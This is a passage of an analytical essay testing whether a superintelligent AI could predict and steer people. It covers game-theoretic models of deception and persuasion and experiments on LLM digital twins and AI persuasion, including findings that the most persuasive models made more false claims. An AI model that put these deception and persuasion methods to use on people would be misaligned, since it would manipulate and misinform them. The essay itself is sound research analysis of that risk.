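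## Predicting and steering a weaker mind by simulating it

The third premise is that a much more capable agent can predict a less capable one well enough to steer its choices. An agent that could do this would not need a military lead.

The forum essay *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* claims that any naturally evolved mind will have exploits that others can discover, like the flaws hackers find in software, because such a mind is probably an untidy assembly of parts working outside the environment it evolved in. The comparison makes it likely that people have weaknesses, and fraudsters have long exploited them. But a software flaw may let an attacker crash a program without controlling what it does next. Similarly, almost everyone sees the same optical illusions, but no known image makes people give away their property.

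### Four things called simulation

"Simulating a mind" can mean anything from running an opinion poll to copying a brain.

The least demanding method uses *statistics about a population*. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate what share of a country holds an opinion to within about three percentage points, and a pocket calculator can do the sums. To tell an advertisement that persuades 3% of people from one that persuades 2%, an advertiser needs to show each to about 4,000 people. The advertiser learns nothing about any individual this way, but if ten million people then see the better advertisement, it will persuade about 100,000 more of them than the other would have.

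A *profile* describes one person by details such as age, address, purchases and past donations. Predicting from a profile still takes little computation, since the main step is to look up what similar people did. The data are harder to get, because somebody has to record them and link them to the right person. A profile works well for choices that similar people have often made, such as whether to renew a subscription, but is little help in a situation that nobody has faced.

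A *working model* of a person's choices takes a description of a situation and returns that person's likely response. Its owner can ask, for example, what the person would do if an offer came from a friend instead of a bank. Building one requires either a long record of the person's responses to varied situations or a general model of human behaviour, such as a large language model, adjusted to the individual. Each question takes one run, so comparing a thousand wordings of an offer takes a thousand. Researchers have begun to measure how accurate such models are.

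A *full emulation* would reproduce the brain itself, which would require a scan of the entire brain and an understanding of neurons that scientists do not have. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so storing one four-byte number for each would take 400 terabytes, and nobody knows how many numbers each connection needs. The owner of a working emulation could put an argument to it, watch the response, restore the earlier state and try another. But the copy would start to differ from the original as soon as the original had a conversation or a bad night's sleep that the copy did not.

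Steering people with emulations is far beyond present science, whereas advertisers have used population statistics for about a century.

### Predicting a choice and changing it

We can write a person's choice as *f*(*x*), where *x* is a message and *f* represents everything about the person and the circumstances that determines the response. An agent predicts the choice by working out *f*(*x*) for the message the person will receive. To steer the choice, the agent has to find a message for which *f*(*x*) is the choice it wants, and there may be no such message. For example, a lifelong supporter of a political party is very hard to sway, even though their vote is very easy to predict.

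A search for a persuasive message can also turn up mostly the model's errors. Suppose a model of a customer is right about 99% of messages, and one message in 10,000 would get the customer to sign a bad contract. Among a million candidate messages, 100 would work, and the model would correctly predict success for 99 of them. But it would also wrongly predict success for 1% of the other 999,900, or about 10,000. Only about one in a hundred of the messages selected would work. An agent that could try several messages and observe the results would do better, although each failure would give the customer a reason to be suspicious.

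How easily a deceiver can manipulate a victim also depends on its access to the victim's decision process. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box from white-box manipulation. A black-box deceiver can only observe which inputs lead to which outputs, and has to learn the pattern before the victim gets irritated and starts behaving differently. A white-box deceiver knows the decision process or can alter it. For example, someone with an AI system's weights can calculate which changes to an input will alter its output. Nobody has that kind of access to a human brain, so an AI agent whose weights have been stolen or published may be easier to manipulate than the person it works for.

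### Matching pennies

Sometimes even unlimited intelligence is no help in predicting an opponent. In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, the guesser wins a penny from the hider, and if they differ, the hider wins a penny from the guesser. If the hider shows heads with probability *p*, the guesser should bet on the likelier side, which brings an average gain per round of

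|2*p* − 1| pennies.

The guesser wins about 200 pennies over a thousand rounds if *p* = 0.6, but if *p* = 0.5 it wins nothing on average, however intelligent it is.

The hider must also make each choice independently of the last. Someone who shows heads exactly half the time, but switches sides in 60% of rounds, loses as much as someone who shows heads 60% of the time, because the guesser can bet on a switch. People find it hard to choose randomly enough on their own, but they can toss a coin. Even a perfect emulation of the hider's brain would then not help the guesser, unless the guesser could also predict the coin.

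This defence has no downside only because heads and tails are equally good for the hider. A tax office that checks accounts at random gives up little, and cheats can't work out whom it will check. A voter who tossed a coin to choose between the candidates would be just as hard to steer, but would no longer be expressing a preference.

### How much larger a predicting machine has to be

A hider who has to follow a fixed rule is predictable in principle. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, worked out how much more complex the guesser must be to benefit. In this model, each player picks a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and may pick it at random. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's last move determines which state comes next. For example, a machine that cooperates until its opponent cheats, and then never cooperates again,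 needs only two states. The two machines play each other forever. One side wins whatever the other loses, and the score is the average per round.

Let the smaller machine have *n* states and the larger one *m*. Ben-Porath proved that as both grow, the larger machine's advantage disappears if

ln(*m*) / *n* → 0.

This covers every case in which *m* is a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or even *n*¹⁰⁰. To keep an advantage, the larger machine has to be exponentially larger.

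In matching pennies, the weaker player can defend itself by tossing a coin *n* times before the game and building a machine that repeats those *n* moves in order. If the opponent's larger machine starts a pass through the list in a given state, its guesses depend only on the moves so far in that pass, so each has a 50% chance of being right. If *n* is 1,000, the chance of at least 600 correct guesses in the pass is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A machine with a million states could start the pass in any of them, so the chance that at least one starting state leads to 600 or more correct guesses is at most a million times as great, or about one in 7,000. Almost any list will therefore keep the larger machine below 60%, however many times the moves repeat.

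Later work found how many states a guesser needs to overcome this protection. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) showed that in matching pennies, a guesser needs roughly 2ⁿ states to predict almost every move of an *n*-state machine. The change is gradual, because a guesser with about 1.999ⁿ states still wins nearly all the time. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) proved that a single machine with not much more than 2ⁿ states can beat every *n*-state machine in all but finitely many rounds, and that no machine with far fewer than 2ⁿ states can.

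The exponential requirement is a weaker guarantee than it sounds because it counts states instead of bits of memory. A memory of 1,000 bits can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different states, so a guesser needs only a little more than 1,000 bits to predict any thousand-state machine. Even a cheap calculator can store that much. In effect, the guesser needs enough memory to hold the hider's entire list of moves, so the protection is strong only if the hider's behaviour is complicated enough to need a very long description.

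The guesser also needs all those states only because it doesn't know which machine it is facing. One of Ben-Porath's steps shows that *n* states are enough against a *known* opponent with *n* states, because the guesser can run a copy of the opponent alongside the game and read off each move before the opponent makes it. Secrecy therefore protects the weaker side more than complexity does. AI agents are more vulnerable if their weights leak, and people would be more vulnerable if they had been emulated.

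People have habits, so a fairly small model can predict their behaviour better than chance. Ben-Porath's theorem limits what a guesser can win from a hider who defends perfectly, but that limit doesn't apply when the hider doesn't know there is a game.

### Reasoning one level deeper

One agent can outwit another by remembering more moves, or by working out what the other will conclude from each move. Alon and colleagues simulated the second ability. Their simplest agents react to events without modelling anyone. A level-0 agent assumes that others are simple agents like these and tries to work out which type it has met. A level-1 agent assumes that others are at level 0, so it can predict how its own actions will change their beliefs. In this framework, no agent can represent another that reasons at least as deeply as it does.

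In one of the games, a sender divides a unit of money between itself and a receiver in each of twelve rounds. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A level-0 receiver expects either a selfish sender, who starts low and raises the offer after a rejection, or a sender who makes offers at random. Rejecting low offers leads a selfish sender to raise them but doesn't influence a random one, so a receiver who thinks the offers are random accepts them all.

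The level-1 sender takes advantage of this by opening with a fairly generous offer, which a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random, and the sender then cuts them sharply. The low offers don't change the receiver's mind, because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. In the simulations, the deceptive sender kept 40–70% more than the receiver expected it to.

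A second game shows the value and limits of deeper reasoning. The computer chooses one of two games at random and tells only the row player which it is. The row player picks Top or Bottom while the column player picks a column. The table shows how much the column player pays the row player, and a negative number means the row player pays the column player.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
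| Game 1, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A row player who expects the column player to choose at random picks Top in game 1 and Bottom in game 2. A level-0 column player who sees Top therefore infers game 1, chooses Middle from then on and loses nothing. But a level-1 row player bluffs in game 1 by playing Bottom, so the level-0 column player infers game 2, chooses Left and loses 4. A level-2 column player recognises the bluff, chooses Right and wins 2.

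Reasoning further ahead can also backfire, because it helps only players who correctly judge how far ahead their opponent is reasoning. If the level-2 column player met a simple row player who played Top in game 1, it would mistake the move for a bluff, choose Right and lose 2, whereas a level-0 player would have lost nothing.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A shallow agent can't work out a deeper agent's plan, but it may notice that the other's behaviour doesn't fit anything it expected. Alon and colleagues gave the shallower agents two checks. The first tests whether the opponent's moves look typical of any opponent the agent can imagine. In the money-dividing game, the receiver does this by compressing the list of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program. Random offers are hard to compress, so a list that compresses too easily is suspicious. The second tests whether the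 agent's total earnings are within the range it would expect from such an opponent.

If no imaginable opponent passes both checks, the agent stops relying on its predictions. In the money-dividing game, it rejects every further offer. In the game with two tables, the row player switches to the move whose worst possible result is least bad, and both sides end up with zero. Rejecting every offer also hurts the receiver, but the sender, who reasons more deeply, can foresee this and has a reason not to provoke it. In Alon and colleagues' examples, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

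The defence has drawbacks. A receiver with strict settings mistakes honest random senders for deceivers and loses the income they would have provided. A deceiver can also simulate the alarm and keep its offers just within the limits, though it then earns less than it would from an undefended receiver. Some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half, and no setting was best against every sender.

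These results come from simulated agents in two small games, and people are more flexible. They can ask a friend for advice or learn about a trick from the news. But hanging up on a caller whose offer seems too good is much the same policy, and it works even if the caller is far more intelligent. The person has to be able to leave and have some idea of what normal behaviour looks like. Citizens can't leave a government as easily as customers can usually leave a seller. Somebody who had relied on the same manipulative adviser since childhood might never notice anything unusual.

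### Persuading a rational judge

One person can steer another without deceiving them. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but must report the results honestly, and the judge knows what the prosecutor chose.

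A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with a flawed one that, out of every 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is then guilty with a probability of exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. The conviction rate is 60%, even though the judge is fully rational and knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

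The judge is no worse off. He or she gets 70 of the 100 verdicts right (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if everyone had been acquitted. The prosecutor has designed the investigation so that the judge gains nothing from it. But the 30 innocent people who are convicted are much worse off. A voter or customer who reasons perfectly may likewise help to harm someone else without being harmed.

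Rationality does limit what the prosecutor can achieve. Before seeing the evidence, a rational person's expected belief after seeing it must equal their present belief. In the example, 60% × 50% + 40% × 0% = 30%. It follows that if someone now gives a claim probability *p* and will act only once its probability reaches *t*, then

chance of persuading them ≤ *p*/*t*.

For the judge, this limit is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. A judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants. Someone who thinks a stranger's investment scheme has a 1% chance of being sound, and would invest only if 90% confident, will invest at most 1.1% of the time. The limit does not depend on how intelligent the persuader is.

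It also shows how much a prosecutor gains from a better model of the judge. The best investigation leaves the judge exactly undecided, so a small misjudgement ruins it. If the judge secretly requires 51% certainty, the conviction rate falls from 60% to zero. A prosecutor unsure of the judge's standard might aim for 55% certainty, which would produce convictions in 0.3/0.55, or about 55%, of cases. Knowing the exact standard would raise that to 0.3/0.51, or about 59%, only about four percentage points more than the cautious guess achieves.

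Other economists have studied what the prosecutor needs to know. Robertson considers a judge who especially dislikes convicting innocent people, and finds that the result depends on the prosecutor knowing exactly how strong that dislike is. If a wrongful conviction feels twice as bad as a correct verdict feels good, the judge requires 75% certainty and the conviction rate can't exceed 40%. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops the assumption that the prosecutor knows how common guilt is. If only 25% of defendants were guilty and the judge knew it, the original investigation would raise the probability of guilt to just 44%, and the judge would acquit everyone.

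Kamenica (2019) points out that this model gives the persuader, here the prosecutor, more power to commit to a rule for disclosing information than other models of communication do. Most advertisers and politicians can hide bad results, and a rational audience that knows this will trust them less.

People are easier to persuade if they misunderstand how somebody selected the evidence. Suppose a company runs 20 trials of a useless product, each with a 5% chance of a favourable result by luck. It has a 64% chance of getting at least one favourable result, and it publishes only that one. A reader who thinks there was a single trial will be far too impressed, and the limit of *p*/*t* will not protect them. A more capable agent could take advantage of this by controlling what people see and hiding how it made the selection. That is manipulation in the terms used here, because it exploits the reader's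 reasoning. A rival who publishes the other 19 results can undo it without being especially intelligent.

### Chaos and feedback

People who doubt that superintelligent AI could control humans sometimes appeal to chaos. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially, so that even someone with unlimited intelligence and the correct equations can't predict the distant future. If an error of size *e* doubles every *d* days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size *E*, the forecast lasts for

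*d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only ten days, and a further thousandfold improvement adds another ten. Weather forecasts behave somewhat like this, and after about ten days they are less accurate than assuming the usual weather for the season.

Single neurons and small networks of neurons can also behave chaotically. If the whole brain does too, an AI might be unable to predict how someone will respond to an argument next month, however good its model of that person is. It would then struggle to control them precisely over the long term. But neurons do not always behave chaotically, and nobody knows whether small disturbances in them usually grow enough to change a decision. Many decisions are clearly stable. For example, most people would refuse to sell their house for a dollar even if a few of their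 neurons fired differently.

Many averages also remain predictable in chaotic systems. July in Madrid will be hotter than January, even though nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day next July. Suppose a message has an independent 2% chance of changing each of a million votes. The number that change will almost certainly be between 19,700 and 20,300, even though nobody can tell which ones. That may be enough to decide a close election.

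The main reply to the argument from chaos is that steering doesn't require long-range prediction. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path far ahead, but can keep it where the flippers can reach it. If a small deviation from a planned course doubles every hour, an uncorrected deviation of one millimetre grows to about a kilometre in 20 hours. Someone who corrects it every hour never has to deal with more than a few millimetres. An AI that talks to somebody every day can similarly see how they reacted to its last remark and adjust the next one.

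This reply is convincing, but it depends on continued access. An assistant that somebody consults every day has many chances to correct mistakes, while the sender of a single letter or advertisement has none. A friend or rival adviser who also talks to the person every day can correct a deviation before it grows, even if they are less intelligent than the AI that caused it. The person can also stop listening to the AI, or make some decisions at random.

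### The version of the premise that survives

These results support the claim that a more capable agent can shift people's choices in its favour if it controls much of what they see and interacts with them repeatedly, and if they do not understand how it selects its messages. None of the results supports the stronger claim that an agent far enough ahead could make anyone choose anything. Theory does not determine how large the shift would be, which depends on how predictable people are and how strongly messages affect them.

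The weaker version threatens elections and contracts in different ways. Someone who wants to win an election needs only a small average shift among many voters, so population statistics may be enough without simulating any individual. Getting a particular person to sign a ruinous contract takes a large change in their behaviour, which requires a better model and gives them more chances to notice something odd. However, a seller with millions of customers can accept a low success rate and profit from the few who sign.

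One party can steer another without being more intelligent. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor may be no more intelligent than the judge, and gains the advantage by deciding which investigation takes place. An ordinary company that controlled what most people read could have similar influence. Greater intelligence would help it choose its messages and hide its methods, but an independent source of information would protect its readers in either case.

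## How well people can be modelled and persuaded in experiments

The third premise is that a model can predict what a particular person will do, and that such predictions help somebody change what the person does. Researchers can test these two claims separately, and since 2024 they have tested both with large language models. Some compare a simulated person's answers with the real person's. Others have an AI argue with volunteers and measure how far the volunteers' opinions move.

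### Simulating particular people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects ranging from their childhood to their political views. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview and told it to answer other questions as that person would.

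The 85% accuracy often quoted for this work is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, as Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, and many of their answers changed, so the simulations got fewer than 85% of the answers right. The figure applies to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

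Park and colleagues have since revised the study to use Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. Simulations based on interviews match 69.4% of a person's survey answers, while people match 79.5% of their own earlier answers. The ratio is now 87%. Adding answers from other parts of the survey raises accuracy to 72.8% and the ratio to 92%.

These ratios look impressive partly because it is easy to score well. Someone who knew nothing about the individuals, and always chose the most common answer in the sample, would be right 59.3% of the time, for a ratio of 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the distance between this simple guess and people's own consistency a simulation covers. For interviews alone it is

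(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 50%,

and for interviews and surveys together it is 67%. A simulation that knows only demographic facts, such as age, race and political party, covers about 5%.

A long interview reveals a good deal about someone's other opinions. Sometimes the model finds the answer in the transcript, and sometimes it makes an ordinary inference, for example that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of the interview is unnecessary. When the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

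The simulations were much less useful for predicting what people did with money. In the economic games, players made choices such as how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on interviews and surveys missed a person's choice by 0.29 on average. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and predicting that people would repeat their own earlier choices gave an error of 0.21. The simulated players stayed too close to the choice that would earn the most money, however much information about the person the model was given. This is a serious weakness in a tool for manipulation, because a manipulator wants to know which mistakes a person will make.

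A manipulator also needs to predict how people respond when something changes, such as the wording of a request. In the five psychology experiments, the simulations ranked the effects by size almost correctly but typically overestimated them about fivefold. The ranking could be enough to choose the better of two messages, but five experiments are too few to tell.

### Unfamiliar questions

In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues set out to predict human choices in general. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. *Nature* published the study in 2025. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), the resulting model, also called Centaur, appears to predict some participants' decisions effectively, and its creators see it as a candidate for a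 unified theory of cognition.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) disputes the part about cognition. It argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism that produces it, and that the same method would probably fit any data with regular patterns, even data that did not come from humans. This objection would matter to a manipulator only if the predictions were wrong. They could be wrong for a new trick, because a model that has learned only patterns is most reliable in situations like those in its training data.

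Peng and colleagues tested how well models predict people's answers to unfamiliar questions. They used "digital twins", language models given detailed information about one real person. The information came from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. *Twin-2K-500* had reported that twins reached 87% of people's own consistency, the same kind of ratio as the 85%. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm and willingness to share misinformation.

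| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 63% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 75% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 75% | 0.20 |

Accuracy here means 100% minus the average error as a share of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins distinguish between people who answer the same question. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means the twins would correctly pick which of two people scores higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1. The best correlation from any version was 0.23.

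The twins' performance also varied a lot by subject. They did relatively well on personality and worse on politics. Their answers were similar to one another, and they often gave facts that their human counterparts did not know. In repeats of famous experiments, the twins sometimes showed the original effect strongly but did not show it in a new setting, probably because their training data included the famous version.

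The two projects' findings can be reconciled despite their different headline figures, because Park and colleagues mostly asked about attitudes close to those people had already described, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. Current models can therefore fill in gaps in what somebody has said about themselves, but they barely predict how that person will differ from others when facing something new. Premise 3 requires simulations that do both well.

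### How far AI changes opinions

AI can be persuasive without simulating anybody accurately. An early experiment suggested that personal information helps a great deal. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a working paper that led to a journal article in 2025, Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, one side received basic personal details about its opponent. People who debated GPT-4 when it had these details had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's position than people who debated a human. If half of those debating a human moved, about 64% of those debating GPT-4 with personal details would.

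Without the details, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. With about 200 people in each of four groups, the two results could differ by chance, so they do not prove that the details increased the advantage. A much larger study measured the effect of personal information directly.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The AI moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, or 26.5 points among people who initially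 disagreed.

Unlike these experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, in four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

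| Persuader | Number | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 12.9 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points in that experiment. Of the people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

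In the last experiment, the persuaders asked participants to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, they increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence. The canvassers had to type their appeals, though, and might do better in person.

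### Information or knowledge of the individual

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models people's initial opinions and their written reasons for them, and trained others on this information together with nine facts such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, less than a twentieth of the total effect, and no method added more than one point. If the AI were persuading people by modelling each listener, personal information should have made it much more persuasive.

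The same study tested the kind of search that premise 3 describes. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the best prediction. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models but only about 0.6 for the most advanced closed ones. Choosing messages by prediction therefore works to some extent, but mainly by finding what persuades people in general, since personal data hardly improved the choice.

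Telling the AI to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy in the study, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across models and strategies, AIs that made more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive.

The experiments with debaters produced stronger evidence, because Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down. It normally sent about 294 words in less than a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The model was the same, with the same ability to understand the person it was talking to, but its conversations now contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37.

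The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies an average of between four and five per conversation after coaching. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and persuaded people no better. The debaters may have chosen their claims more carefully, or people may stop responding to extra claims from a slow writer. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot separate their effects.

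The results also don't rule out some modelling of individuals. Even an AI without personal data can respond to what its partner writes. In the 2025 study, conversations with AI were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI. Some of the difference may come from the AI adapting to its partner, though a conversation also has room for more facts.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game designed to isolate this ability. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target initially knows only some of the proposals' effects. It will pick the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but a different one if it learns everything. The persuader therefore has to work out what the target knows and wants, then share those two facts and withhold the others.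 In half of the games, the researchers showed the persuader what the target knew and wanted. In the other half, the persuader had to ask. The table shows how often human persuaders and o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, succeeded.

| Target | o3, had to ask | Humans, had to ask | o3, was shown | Humans, were shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rational computer program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
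| People playing an assigned role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own views | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out what the target wanted, it did no better than chance against the program, which responded only to relevant facts. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed twice as many facts. Yet it persuaded real people at least as often as the humans did, while asking them few questions. People were more cooperative than the program. They volunteered information, and they may have been willing to accept the persuader's choice when two proposals seemed equally good. In the games with people, o3's lead over the human persuaders was significant only when it had been shown what the target knew and wanted.

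These results support the view that AI can be very persuasive without a good model of its listener. But o3 also used such a model very well when given one. The 94% comes from only 18 games, so the true rate could be much lower, but o3 also outperformed humans with the other two targets. Personal data may have added little in the political experiments because the same facts tend to persuade most people. In the game, the right facts depended on the listener. Personal data could therefore be much more useful to a seller or negotiator dealing with people who want different things. Models stronger than o3 may also have learned to ask better questions.

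### From opinions to actions

Information may also matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations averaging seven minutes increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

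Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people form a specific plan to act, the best single technique, added 21.2 points. A combined strategy, which let the AI choose among all the techniques as it went along, added 23.7 points. The AI could adapt this strategy to each person, so some modelling may have helped, but the gain over the best single technique was only 2.5 points.

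The versions of the AI that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, and all had fairly similar effects on signing, so they could have missed a weak relationship between the two effects. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Getting a sympathiser to sign takes much less influence than turning an opponent into a supporter.

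### False claims

Many of the AI's claims were false, so persuading people by giving them more information could misinform them. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but the most persuasive versions were less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average was fewer than six claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

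The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making many claims. If so, better fact-checking by developers might reduce it without making the AI much less persuasive.

Listeners could not make this check themselves. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Exploiting this weakness is manipulation, even though it doesn't require simulating the victim, and the same falsehoods would work on many people at once.

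### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The charity appeals had no detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

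The two studies suggest that most of the change in opinion fades within weeks, but a small part lasts much longer. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. The lasting part is evidence that participants did not just say what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The fading hardly matters to someone who wants a one-time decision, such as a donation or signature, because the decision stands after the person's enthusiasm wears off. An AI that people talk to every week might also renew its effect before it faded, but neither study tested repeated conversations on the same issue over months.

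### Outside the experiment

The participants in these studies were paid volunteers who had agreed to a text conversation. In the experiments with debaters, the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which is a long time to discuss politics with a stranger. If only one person in fifty were willing to do this in daily life, an effect of 13 points would change the population's average opinion by about a quarter of a point. Getting people's attention may therefore matter more than persuading them more skilfully. People might also respond differently if they knew they were talking to AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

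Persuaders outside experiments also have competitors, whereas each participant in the studies by Hackenburg's group heard from one persuader at a time, with nobody to dispute the claims. If opposing effects subtracted, someone who heard the AI argue one side and an elite debater argue the other would move 4.6 points towards the AI's side, and two equally persuasive AI systems would cancel out. The effects may not subtract, though, because a critic who exposed one false claim might make the listener distrust the other 36, or the listener might find dozens of claims from each side confusing and keep their original view.

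The stakes were small as well. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a real decision, but it doesn't show that an AI could get somebody to hand over their savings. The human persuaders were also strangers who hadn't built up any trust with their audience. People often take advice on important decisions from friends, relatives or doctors, and an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger might not be more persuasive than someone they trust.

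### Whether more capable models persuade more

Greater capability seems to make AI more persuasive, but not by much. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared models of different sizes in 2025, ten times as much training computation added about 1.6 points. If this continued, doubling the average effect of 9.4 points would take roughly 800,000 times as much computation. Among models that companies had trained further with their own methods, there was no reliable relationship between size and persuasion. GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. Its March 2025 version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version.

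Later models are not clearly much more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, and the models in the experiments with debaters, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved them by about 13. The comparison is rough because the issues and instructions differed, but language models improved much more at programming and mathematics over that year. Persuasion may have improved less because people can take in only so many claims in a quarter of an hour. If so, a far more intelligent AI would need to do something other than make more claims to be much more persuasive, such as use knowledge of the individual, which present models mostly lack.

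An advantage in persuasion may also depend more on what developers train a model for than on its general intelligence. A Llama model with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when it used the method of choosing among 12 replies. So a company or government with the best AI would not automatically have the most persuasive one, and a much weaker rival could come close by training specifically for persuasion.

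## Whether equal rights presuppose roughly equal minds

The fourth premise is that democracy and markets depend on rough equality between the participants. A moral reason to believe this is that people who were far more capable than the rest might no longer owe them equal rights. A practical reason is that they might still owe the rest equal rights, but nobody could force them to respect those rights. Some of the oldest arguments about equality confuse being justified in ruling with being able to rule.

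### Equality as mutual danger

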